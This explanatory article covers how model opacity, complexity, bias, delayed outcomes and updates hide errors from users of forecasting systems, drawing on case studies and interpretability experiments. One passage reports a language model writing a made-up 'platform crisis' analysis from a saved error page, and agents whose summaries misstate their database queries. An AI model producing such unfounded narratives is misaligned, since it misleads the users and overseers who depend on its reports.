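# How model opacity affects users' ability to detect errors in automated forecasting systems

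## What is an opaque forecasting system, and what counts as an error in one?

A forecasting system is the data, model, software and display that together produce a prediction for someone to act on. Shops use them to decide how much stock to order, weather services to warn of snow, and banks to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Most people who act on the predictions did not build the system and see only the number it displays. The system is opaque to them to the degree that they cannot find out how it reached that number. This matters for detecting errors because a faulty calculation can produce a number as plausible as a sound one would. Experiments with transparent models have given less support than one might expect to the idea that showing people more of a system's workings helps them detect errors.

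### One forecast, from the till to the order

Take an invented supermarket chain that has to decide how many tubs of vanilla ice cream to send to one store next week.

1. The store's tills record sales of 400 tubs in each of the last four weeks. A program collects these figures and tidies them, for instance by deleting duplicates.
2. The model averages the four weeks and gets 400. A half-price promotion starts on Monday, and in past ice cream promotions sales rose by half, so the model multiplies by 1.5 and gets 600.
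3. The software sends 600 to a planner's screen, perhaps beside a graph of recent sales.
4. The planner accepts the number or changes it (an adjustment), and a lorry brings the tubs.

Real retail forecasting is messier. *Forecasting*, a survey of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), notes that a single product often has a short sales history and may never have been promoted before. Some models therefore estimate a promotion's effect from many products at once. Managers often forecast promotions by adjusting the computer's figure, with uneven results.

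A model error is a fault in data, code, design or use that makes forecasts worse than they should be. These errors can enter at any of the four steps, and at least six kinds could occur in the ice cream forecast.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | On the planner's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The freezer broke down for one of the four weeks. The tills recorded no sales, and the model treats that as no demand. | 450 instead of 600 |
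| Code | A bug makes the program look up this week in the promotion calendar when it needs next week, so it finds no promotion. | 400 instead of 600 |
| Design | The modeller gave every ice cream the same uplift of 1.5, but half-price vanilla sells double. | 600 instead of 800 |
| Drift | The uplift of 1.5 was right until a rival across the road began to match every promotion. It is now 1.2. | 600 instead of 480 |
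| Wrong input | A clerk enters the promotion under the product code for chocolate. | 400 instead of 600 |
| Use outside the model's range | The chain launches a mango flavour, and someone runs the vanilla model on it. | 600, with no mango sales to support it |

None of these numbers looks absurd. The bug and the clerk's slip both produce 400, which is also what the store sells in an ordinary week. The categories also overlap a little, because one could blame drift on a design that didn't provide for updating the uplift.

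A model's output may not show that the model is being used outside its range. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a medical example in which a usually reliable system is given a case unlike its training data and confidently predicts a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician does not question the prediction. The planner is hardly better placed than the model to forecast demand for the mango ice cream. Petropoulos and colleagues note that demand for new products is among the hardest things managers have to forecast, because there are no past data.

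### A wrong forecast without a fault

A forecast miss is a gap between forecast and outcome, and it can occur without any model error. Suppose a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry. If the forecast was sound, about three in ten such days will be dry, so one dry day is very weak evidence of a model error.

It takes many forecasts to tell a faulty system from bad luck. If a sound system gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, five or fewer will be wet about 15% of the time, treating the days as independent. With 100 such days, the chance of 50 or fewer being wet is below one in ten thousand, so luck is no longer a serious explanation. Someone who uses a forecast a few times a year may never collect enough cases to make this check.

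A forecast can also match the outcome when the system has a bug. Suppose the bug in the promotion calendar causes a forecast of 400 tubs, but a cold week keeps customers at home and the store sells exactly 400. The bug is still there for the next promotion.

Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, used this distinction in two experiments. Participants used a snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school, and some also saw raw data behind the forecast. In one experiment, the forecasts went wrong only because weather is hard to predict, and the raw data agreed with them. In the other, the algorithm miscalculated, so the forecast disagreed with the raw data. An attentive participant who saw the raw data could catch the miscalculation before the snow fell, but had no way to catch the errors in the first experiment. A fair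 test of whether people detect errors therefore needs errors that they could notice from what they can see or already know.

### Opaque for what reason, and to whom?

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and complexity of the models. Any of the three could make the ice cream forecast opaque.

If the chain buys its forecasts from a software firm that will not reveal the formula, the opacity comes from secrecy. According to Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, organisations usually justify such secrecy by saying that the method is a trade secret or that people affected by the decisions would learn to game the system. The two law professors accept that either claim can be true, but argue against taking them at face value, since secrecy can also hide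 bias, inefficiency or careless design. They add that people often overstate technical opacity. Even for a model that nobody can fully interpret, a developer can disclose what kind of data went into it, its main design choices and its error rates.

If the firm hands over its code, a planner who cannot read it is no better off. This is what Burrell meant by a lack of technical knowledge. Training would help, at least while the formula is as simple as an average times 1.5.

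Publishing the model would help much less if the firm replaced that formula with a neural network, a model whose output depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights learned from data. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to explain why next week's figure is 600. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who could in principle understand such a machine may fail in practice, because it has too many connections for anyone to go through.

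Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the system. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition that a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining what it does. The person who wrote the ice cream model can recompute 600 in a few seconds, but the planner, who sees only the 600, cannot. What people need to know also varies with their job. In Zednik's example of a bank that scores loan applications, the teller needs to know what to type into the income field and which output to pass on, while the engineer needs to know how to find and change the variables between input and output.

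Users can see the inputs and calculation of a transparent model but not those of a black-box model. Even with a transparent model, users may not understand what they see, and what they see may leave out part of the system. A planner who sees the formula "average of four weeks × 1.5" cannot tell from it that a freezer was broken during one of those weeks. The store manager knows about the freezer but may never have seen the formula. The knowledge needed to detect an error is often split between people in this way.

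### Catching an error, following it, and rejecting a good forecast

Detecting an error means noticing that an output is wrong and giving a better one, even without understanding the cause. If the bug produces a forecast of 400, a planner who remembers the promotion and enters 580 has detected the error, even without knowing about the bug. A planner who senses a problem but enters 1,000 has not detected it, because 1,000 is further from 600 than 400 is.

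Psychologists use signal detection theory to sort yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty into four outcomes. Short applies it to the snow forecast, where the school should close if at least 6 inches fall. The theory also applies to a person checking forecasts for faults.

| Outcome | Snow forecast | Person checking a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Points to closing, and the school should close | Rejects a faulty forecast |
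| Miss | Points to staying open, and the school should close | Accepts a faulty forecast |
| False alarm | Points to closing, and the school should stay open | Rejects a sound forecast |
| Correct rejection | Points to staying open, and the school should stay open | Accepts a sound forecast |

Here, a "miss" is a forecast error that leads to the wrong decision about closing the school. If the system predicts 3 inches of snow and 5 fall, the forecast is off by 2 inches, but the school is still right to stay open. If it predicts 4 inches and 6 fall, the error is the same size, but the school should have closed.

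The hit rate, or the share of faulty forecasts a user rejects, means little without the false-alarm rate, or the share of sound forecasts the user rejects. A planner who rejects every forecast has a hit rate of 100% but hasn't distinguished faulty forecasts from sound ones. Suppose instead that a planner reviews 100 forecasts, of which 10 are faulty, and rejects 20, including 8 of the faulty ones. The hit rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 12 out of 90, or about 13%.

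Overreliance is following a system's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats it as a behavior, usually unintentional, and distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a planner who distrusts the system may still follow it because there is no time to do anything else.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what to count as overreliance. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the simple definition above and ten used a stricter one, which counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the system's. The definitions give different results when a planner who has forgotten the promotion would have ordered 400 anyway, sees a faulty forecast of 400 and orders 400. This is overreliance under the simple definition, but the stricter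 one excludes it because the system may have had no influence. The simple definition is suited to studying whether users act on errors, and the stricter one to studying why they do.

Automation bias is one explanation for why users miss errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers distinguish omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the system gave no alert, from commission errors, where they act on a wrong instruction. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students on a simulated flying task. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students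 who had only the gauges. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the same mix of benefit and harm for software that checks prescriptions. The software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when its advice was correct and raised them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. So automation bias is not a reason to avoid using the system. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias, since a planner who had no way of knowing about the broken freezer had no contrary information to discount.

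People can also fail in the other direction, through algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a system's output even though it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they may abandon the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, caution that this result concerns what people do after seeing an algorithm err, although others have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. People who use forecasts will see misses constantly, because even a faultless system produces them.

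### Measuring how far people follow a forecast

Experiments mostly rely on two measures, one of which is deviation, the absolute difference between the system's output and the person's final answer. If the system forecasts 400 and the planner enters 440, the deviation is 40.

Weight of advice also takes account of what the person thought beforehand:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

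Suppose the planner's own first estimate was 500. Then the weight of advice is (440 − 500) / (400 − 500) = 0.6, so the planner moved 60% of the way to the system's figure. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they averaged the two figures, and 1 means they adopted the advice fully. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found an average of only 0.27 when students estimated the dates of historical events and then saw another student's estimate, even though accurate answers earned them money.

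The two measures can give different results. A second planner whose first estimate was 440, and who sticks to it, has the same deviation of 40 but a weight of advice of 0. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) uses both measures for this reason. Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and hard to interpret when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it.

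Neither formula includes the correct value. A weight of 0.6 is sensible if the forecast is sound and harmful if a bug produced it, so an experimenter who wants to study detection has to include outputs known to be wrong. Even then, the two measures can give different impressions of the same person. If the correct figure was 600, the first planner's 440 is slightly better than the forecast of 400 and counts as a small correction when measured by deviation. But that planner began at 500 and moved toward the faulty forecast, which made the order worse.

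## How does complexity hide a mistake from the people who use the forecast?

The ice cream formula has two inputs, a sales average and an uplift, so a planner who knows it and doubts a forecast can redo the calculation in a minute. Many working systems have a hundred or more inputs and many thousands of lines of code. The extra parts make faults more likely. They also make each fault harder to notice, partly because of how such systems behave and partly because of how people work with systems that are usually right.

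### More parts, more faults

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using interpretable models instead and gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and people type the data for it into a survey. If they mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one error.

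If each field independently has a 1% chance of a typo, the chance that all 100 fields are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one typo. That chance rises to 73% with 130 fields and falls to 3% with three.

This assumes that typos are independent, but *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) notes that errors in real data rarely are. If one clerk makes most of the typos, an average of one per form could mean ten on every tenth form and none on the rest. Many typos also won't change the decision. But a judge who sees only the score can't tell which scores were calculated from data with a typo, and according to Rudin, typos have sometimes determined who got bail.

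*Mind the hubris* (2022) applies similar reasoning to code. Suppose programmers leave 10 errors in every 1,000 lines, so a model with 20,000 lines contains 200. If a run uses half of the lines, it includes 100 of those errors. If one in ten of these can change the results without the analyst noticing, 10 matter, and a wrong result is almost certain. These rates are assumptions, though supposedly optimistic ones. Global climate models average 500,000 lines.

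### Output that stays plausible

Someone would notice a forecast of minus 40 tubs, but many faults don't produce anything so odd. In *Are We Lost in the Woods?*, Meijer, Ohl and colleagues (2026) looked for silent faults, which are mistakes that can make a model predict badly without crashing the program. They scanned code for random forests that data scientists had shared on the website Kaggle. A random forest is a model that takes a majority vote among many decision trees. Between 12% and 18% of the programs had a silent fault.

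One program predicted insurance claims from facts such as whether the customer's vehicle had been damaged. It converted "Yes" and "No" answers to numbers separately for the training data and the test data, and "Yes" became 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The program still ran to the end and reported an accuracy. The mistake made that accuracy lower than it should have been, but a poor model would also have low accuracy. Kaggle code is often practice work, and some of the faults on the researchers' list are mild, so the percentages may not apply to systems in daily use.

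Some models produce realistic output even from absurd input. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI weather models, which learn from records of past weather. They started one, Aurora, from a picture of a cat instead of the state of the atmosphere, and it still arrived at realistic weather. They also gave Aurora and another model, AIFS, the real atmosphere of 1 January labelled with the date 1 June. Within days, both forecasts had drifted to temperatures typical of June.

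Anyone could enter the wrong date into a weather model. A forecaster who checked only whether the map looked plausible would miss the error, because a model trained on real weather can produce plausible maps from almost any input. Comparing the forecast with the actual weather would reveal a June forecast in January, but a date that was wrong by two weeks would be much harder to catch.

Some bad inputs do produce visibly bad forecasts. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) fed a different weather model pure random numbers and got smooth, coherent forecasts after a few steps. But when they took real data and added noise that shifted the values up or down on average, the model soon produced obvious nonsense.

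Language models can turn a fault into a convincing story. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system in which a logging bug saved a web error page where the system expected news. From that page, the language model wrote an analysis of a made-up "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) warns of a similar problem with AI agents that query company databases. The written answer may say that it excludes trial accounts when the query included them.

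Automatic monitoring often misses such failures. Of 36 publicly documented AI incidents in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), 19 set off no alert, and people found them through audits, manual reviews or users' complaints. The real share is probably higher, since the collection can't include incidents that nobody has found.

### Faults at the joins: the AXA Rosenberg case

Different people often write different parts of a large system, and each part can pass its own tests even when the connection between two of them is wrong. Wu analysed 22 silent failures in the personal-assistant system. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and the longest occurred in the connections between components, where no test ran. This evidence comes from one system, described by the person who runs it, but a far more expensive case fits the pattern.

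AXA Rosenberg was a Californian investment manager whose computer model chose shares largely without human involvement. The SEC's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The model had three components:

- The alpha model rated companies by their earnings and valuation.
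- The risk model estimated specific risk, which belongs to one company's shares, and common-factor risk, which affects many shares together, for instance all those in the oil industry.
- The optimizer balanced the results of the other two and recommended a portfolio.

In April 2007 the firm's research centre put a new risk model into use, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimizer. Some parts of the risk model sent out decimals and others sent percentages, so the optimizer had to convert the decimals to weigh everything on the same scale, but a mistake in the code prevented the conversion. Nobody independent checked the programmers' work, and the firm's simulations before the launch did not reveal the error.

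A toy calculation, with invented numbers and a simplified formula, illustrates why such an error is hard to see. Suppose a portfolio has a specific risk of 20% and a common-factor risk of 15%. If the two are unrelated, their squares add up:

total risk = √(20² + 15²) = 25

Now suppose the 15% arrives as 0.15 and nothing converts it:

total risk = √(20² + 0.15²) ≈ 20.0

The common-factor risk has disappeared, but a total of 20% looks normal. If the mistake had instead raised 20 to 2,000, someone would probably have noticed on the first day.

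The same mistake would distort the choice between portfolios. A second portfolio with the same specific risk and twice the common-factor risk, 30%, should have a total risk of about 36%. With the error, the total is also 20.0%, so the optimizer would treat a heavy bet on one industry as adding almost no risk. AXA Rosenberg's clients complained that their portfolios were overexposed to certain industries.

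The error went unnoticed for 26 months. In June 2009 an employee working on the next version of the risk model compared its results with those of the 2007 version, noticed something unexpected, and traced it to the missing conversion. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), which concerns the firm's co-founder Barr Rosenberg, found that only Rosenberg and an undisclosed "micro group" of trusted staff had full access to the code, so few people could have examined the whole system.

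The employee wanted to fix the error at once. Rosenberg, who had created the model, told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet, not to inform the chief investment officer, and to leave the correction until the new version came out. Meanwhile, a team in London had been testing the model because of the clients' complaints, and by August it was close to finding the fault. In early September, some of the research staff admitted to the team that the error existed.

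The firm's investment committee approved a correction later that month, although some members did not know it was a correction. In October a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg said he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in it. The chief executive learned of the error from an employee in late November. The firm told the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day SEC examiners arrived. It told clients two weeks later, and until then had blamed the poor returns on market volatility.

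Consultants hired by the firm estimated that the error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them $216,806,864. The firm and its affiliates agreed to repay that sum and pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a bar from the industry. None of them admitted or denied the findings. The SEC (2012) described these as the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model. The firm also reached a $65 million settlement with investors, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011), and its assets under management fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error.

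Complexity only partly explains this. It helped hide the error for the first 26 months, but people then hid it from the clients for more than nine months. The missing conversion was also a simple mistake, which a validator with access to the code might have caught in 2007. The clients had noticed a real symptom but had no way to connect it to a line of code they couldn't see.

*Fixes That Fail* (2021) shows that when one model's output feeds another, making the first model more accurate can make the second one worse, even after retraining. This can happen when the better output has a more complicated pattern and the second model is too simple to use it. The engineers who improved the first model would see only that its test scores had gone up.

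### Tuning that compensates for a fault

Modellers adjust uncertain settings until the output fits known results. If the code contains a mistake, they may adjust for the mistake as well without realising it.

Suppose a bug makes the promotion part of the ice cream program read average sales as 320 tubs instead of 400. Past promotions sold 600 tubs, so a modeller who fits the uplift to them gets 1.875 instead of 1.5, and 320 × 1.875 gives the right answer, 600. If a colleague then fixes the bug, the forecast rises to 400 × 1.875 = 750, and the fix appears to have broken a working model.

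Developers of a climate model at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg found several coding errors in the parts that handle clouds, convection and turbulence. *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2* calls the errors "relatively large, but partly compensating". *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) reports that correcting them raised the model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 3.5°C to about 7°C. The old version already warmed more than the real world had over the twentieth century, so the corrected one was bound to fit the record even less well.

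The team kept the corrections and retuned the model, aiming for a sensitivity of about 3°C and ending at 2.8°C. They did this mainly by changing how strongly the rising air in shallow clouds mixes with the air around it. They were open about the retuning, and they point out that matching past warming isn't a purely empirical result when the modeller knows the answer beforehand. The case doesn't show that anyone had tuned the old version around its bugs, but that version's sensitivity of 3.5°C was unremarkable and gave no sign of them.

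Testing a model under unfamiliar conditions can reveal a hidden fault. CESM2, an American climate model, simulated a much colder last ice age than the geological evidence suggests. *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2* traces the problem to the model's newer cloud code, which included an inappropriate limit on the amount of cloud ice. Removing the limit and using shorter time steps eliminated most of the excess cold.

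### Bias under the noise

A bias is an error that leans in one direction on average, as when forecasts run 2 points too high. Every forecast also has ordinary misses, which can hide the bias for years. How long depends on the size of the bias, b, and the standard deviation of the ordinary misses, σ.

Averaging many misses makes the chance part shrink. The average of n misses varies by about σ/√n through luck alone. A common standard in statistics is a test that wrongly reports a bias 5% of the time and finds a real one 80% of the time. To meet it, the bias has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times as large as the variation due to luck. Setting b = 2.80 × σ/√n and solving for n gives

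n ≈ 7.84 × (σ/b)²

Detecting a bias of 2 points under a spread of 10 points takes n ≈ 7.84 × 25 = 196 forecasts. A planner who gets one forecast a week would need nearly four years to collect them. If the bias were only 1 point, the planner would need 784 forecasts, which would take about 15 years, and the model would surely be replaced before then.

The formula assumes that the misses are independent, and often they aren't. A chain with 200 stores gets 200 forecasts for vanilla every week, but a heatwave raises sales in every store at once, so those forecasts count as far fewer than 200 separate tests.

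Volatility was a believable excuse at AXA Rosenberg because share prices move so much that a client could not easily have distinguished a faulty model from a bad couple of years. The employee who found the error had a much better test, which was to compare two versions of the model on the same market data. Luck affects both versions equally, so any difference between their results must come from the models. That difference might be an intended improvement, but someone with access to the code can check whether it is.

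### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

Users can compare forecasts with outcomes only when the outcomes are known. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose the bug in the promotion calendar again produces a forecast of 400 tubs when customers want 600. The store receives 400, sells out by Thursday, and records sales of 400. The store manager can see from the empty freezer that the forecast was too low, but it matches the sales records exactly. If the chain later re-estimates the uplift from these records, it will conclude that promotions don't increase ice cream sales.

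*Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* analyses this problem for risk scores. A hospital might use a score to pick out patients who are likely to relapse, so that doctors treat them early and most stay well. A new score based on those records would rate the same kind of patient as low-risk. If it replaced the old one, the doctors might stop giving the treatment that had kept the patients well.

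### Updates that users don't hear about

Developers update models because the world changes. In *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2021) tested models that predict how many records a database search will return, and found large errors when the data changed too fast for the updates to keep up. But users learn from experience when to rely on a system and when to doubt it, and an update may make that experience out of date.

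Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot say why an updated model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor can't tell whether the update fixed a mistake or introduced one. Two hospitals can face the same problem at the same time if each updates its copy of the model on its own patients.

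An update can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it less accurate in the cases where users rely on it most. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes a hypothetical doctor who finds a diagnosis model especially helpful for older patients and has seen it be right 95% of the time. An update then raises its accuracy across all patients to 98%. If a tenth of the patients are older, the updated model could reach 98% by being right for every younger patient but only 80% of the older ones, for whom the doctor relies on it most.

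One remedy is to measure compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the old version was correct in 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one is correct in 930 of those, the compatibility is about 98%. The other 20 cases are new errors where users have learned to expect none. Hatherley argues that post-hoc explanations help less because they describe only the current version, not what changed.

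Human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone. Hatherley distinguishes the two cases because people can ask an expert for the reasons, and because one model may affect millions of decisions. Both points are fair, but they make update opacity a more serious form of an old problem rather than a wholly new one. The argument is mostly philosophical, though it draws on an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which updates disrupted users' understanding of a system and the joint performance of people and model fell sharply before recovering.

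*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that announcing every change would overwhelm users with notices about changes that don't concern them, and proposes telling them only when a change passes a set threshold of importance. It also counts many changes outside the model as updates, such as a new way of processing the data or a redesigned screen. A planner whose forecasts have shifted may therefore be right that the model hasn't changed, even though other parts of the system have.

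### Why people stop checking

People can miss even a visible fault if they don't look for it. The students in Skitka's flying task often relied on their automated aid instead of the gauges.

Carelessness explains some of the failure to check forecasts, but so does the time it takes to find a fault. Suppose 2% of forecasts are faulty and a proper check takes ten minutes. On average, a planner has to make 50 checks, or more than eight hours' work, to find one fault. The first 34 checks have about an even chance of finding nothing. If the system improves until only 0.2% of its forecasts are faulty, finding one takes an average of 83 hours. A planner with other things to do will sensibly check less, and will see no harm from it for weeks.

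Users who skip checks also lose practice. Someone who hasn't worked out a forecast by hand for a year may no longer have a clear idea of what a reasonable number would be. Hatherley suggests that when updates lead to conflicting outputs, users may also defer to the system because they are mentally exhausted or assume the latest version must be the best.

Automatic checks can lapse too. In Wu's system, 67 checks ran empty commands for months and reported no problems, just as working checks would if nothing were wrong. A person found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the system's output, while the automatic tests mostly kept passing. Users can therefore be a useful safeguard. But this user had designed the system and knew what its output should look like, which is rarely true of someone who buys a forecast from someone else.

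### When most alarms are false

Users can save effort by checking only the forecasts that a person or a program flags as suspicious. When faults are rare, though, most of the flagged forecasts will be sound. For example, if 2% of 1,000 forecasts are faulty, a checker that flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones will flag 16 faulty forecasts and 98 sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
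|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags (14%) are right. The checker catches 80% of faulty forecasts, but there are 49 sound forecasts for every faulty one, so a false-alarm rate of 10% produces far more false alarms than correct flags. This is the base-rate problem. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6%.

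The flags are still useful. At ten minutes each, checking all 114 takes 19 hours and finds 16 faults, or about 71 minutes per fault, compared with more than eight hours per fault for checking every forecast. But the planner sees six false alarms for every real one, and may start to dismiss the flags without looking. If that happens, all 20 faulty forecasts go through.

As forecasts become more reliable, a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. If only 0.2% of the forecasts were faulty and the checker stayed the same, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. A planner who dismissed 40 flags in a row would then have a roughly even chance of ignoring no real faults.

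## Do people catch more mistakes when they can see inside the model?

In the best-known experiments on this question, people who could see inside a model corrected its worst mistake less than people who couldn't. Showing the calculation can still make an error visible. If the promotion bug occurs and the planner sees "400 × 1.0 = 400" instead of just 400, the missing uplift is on the screen. Planners don't have time to check every forecast, so a display that made the faulty ones easier to spot would help them.

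### The apartment with three bathrooms

In a study published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model's predictions to help them estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. They saw eight features of each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the distance from the subway.

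In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. Four groups saw a model, which used either two features or all eight and was either clear or a black box (a 2×2 design). Participants with a black box saw only the input features and the predicted price, while those with a clear model also saw the number it multiplied each feature by. The fifth group had no model.

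The two-feature model is short enough to write out:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This formula gives a price of $1,015,000 for an ordinary 925-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, which actually sold for $925,000. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000. The groups therefore received almost identical advice but differed in what they could see.

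Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then worked through twelve more without being told the real prices. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

The last two apartments had odd layouts. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the apartment's size, so it predicts 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which the screen showed as $1.5 million. With only one bathroom, the prediction would be $816,000. The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no sale price, but few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a home that small. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the model predicted $1,190,000.

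All participants could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms and the floor area, so they all had grounds to doubt these prices. Those with the clear two-feature model could also see why the prices were wrong, since the formula ignored bedrooms and gave every bathroom the same value.

### Less correction with the formula in view

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected clear models to help people catch the model's mistakes. Seeing the short formula did help people predict the model's output. With the clear two-feature model, their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $239,000 for the black-box groups. Seeing the eight-feature formula seemed to make prediction harder, and the average error was $261,000.

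On the three-bathroom apartment, however, participants with clear models stayed closer to the model's $1.5 million than participants with black boxes. The clear two-feature group averaged $1.48 million, so as a group it barely corrected the model. The other three groups with a model averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million, and people without a model averaged even less. The difference in deviation between clear and black-box models was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, but chance alone would rarely produce it in a sample this large (p = 0.003).

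For the two-bathroom apartment, deviation from the model's price did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants with clear models ended up further from the real price. The two measures can disagree because deviation ignores direction. When the model's price is too high, raising it by $100,000 counts as the same deviation as lowering it by that amount, even though only lowering it corrects the error.

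On the ten ordinary apartments, having a model mattered far more than seeing inside it. The average error was between $232,000 and $248,000 in the four groups with a model and $331,000 in the group without one. Participants would have done even better by accepting the model's price every time. On the real two-bathroom apartment, however, people without a model came closest to the sale price. A black box therefore doesn't protect people from a model's mistakes either, although here it did less harm than the clear version.

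New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the researchers divided the prices by ten in a second experiment with 750 new participants. This time, they also registered in advance their prediction that clear models would make people worse at correcting the mistake. The prediction held for the three-bathroom apartment, which the model now priced at $150,000. The group shown the clear two-feature model estimated $146,000 on average, while the other groups with a model averaged between $122,000 and $136,000.

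### An early estimate or a warning removes the difference

The disadvantage of clear models did not appear in the third experiment. Its 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's price beside their own estimate, and could revise that estimate. Participants with clear models corrected the model's prices for both odd apartments about as much as participants with black boxes did.

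The researchers also used this procedure to calculate weight of advice. On the ordinary apartments, the group averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.64, meaning people moved a little more than halfway to the model's price. People gave clear models somewhat more weight overall, but the preregistered comparison, between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, showed no significant difference.

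In the fourth experiment, with 800 participants, the researchers tested a warning about unusual apartments. All participants used the two-feature model without having to guess its output first. The researchers showed half of them a red message above each odd apartment, pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. They also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1,140,000.

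| Experiment | Participants | Before the final estimate, participants … | Correction of the three-bathroom apartment with a clear model, compared with a black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | guessed the model's price, then saw it | Less |
| 2 | 750 | did the same, with prices divided by ten | Less |
| 3 | 1,000 | gave their own estimate, then saw the model's | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | saw the model's price | Less |
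| 4, warning | 403 | saw the model's price and the warning | No significant difference |

The warning made people correct the model's prices for the unusual apartments more, whichever kind of model they had. This is encouraging because software can detect unusual inputs automatically, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to do so. But their warning appeared only on apartments that the model had overpriced, and it described the problem. In daily use, many flagged forecasts would be sound, and the experiment was too short for participants to grow tired of false alarms. A warning about unusual inputs would also miss the bug in the promotion calendar, which makes the forecast wrong for an ordinary week.

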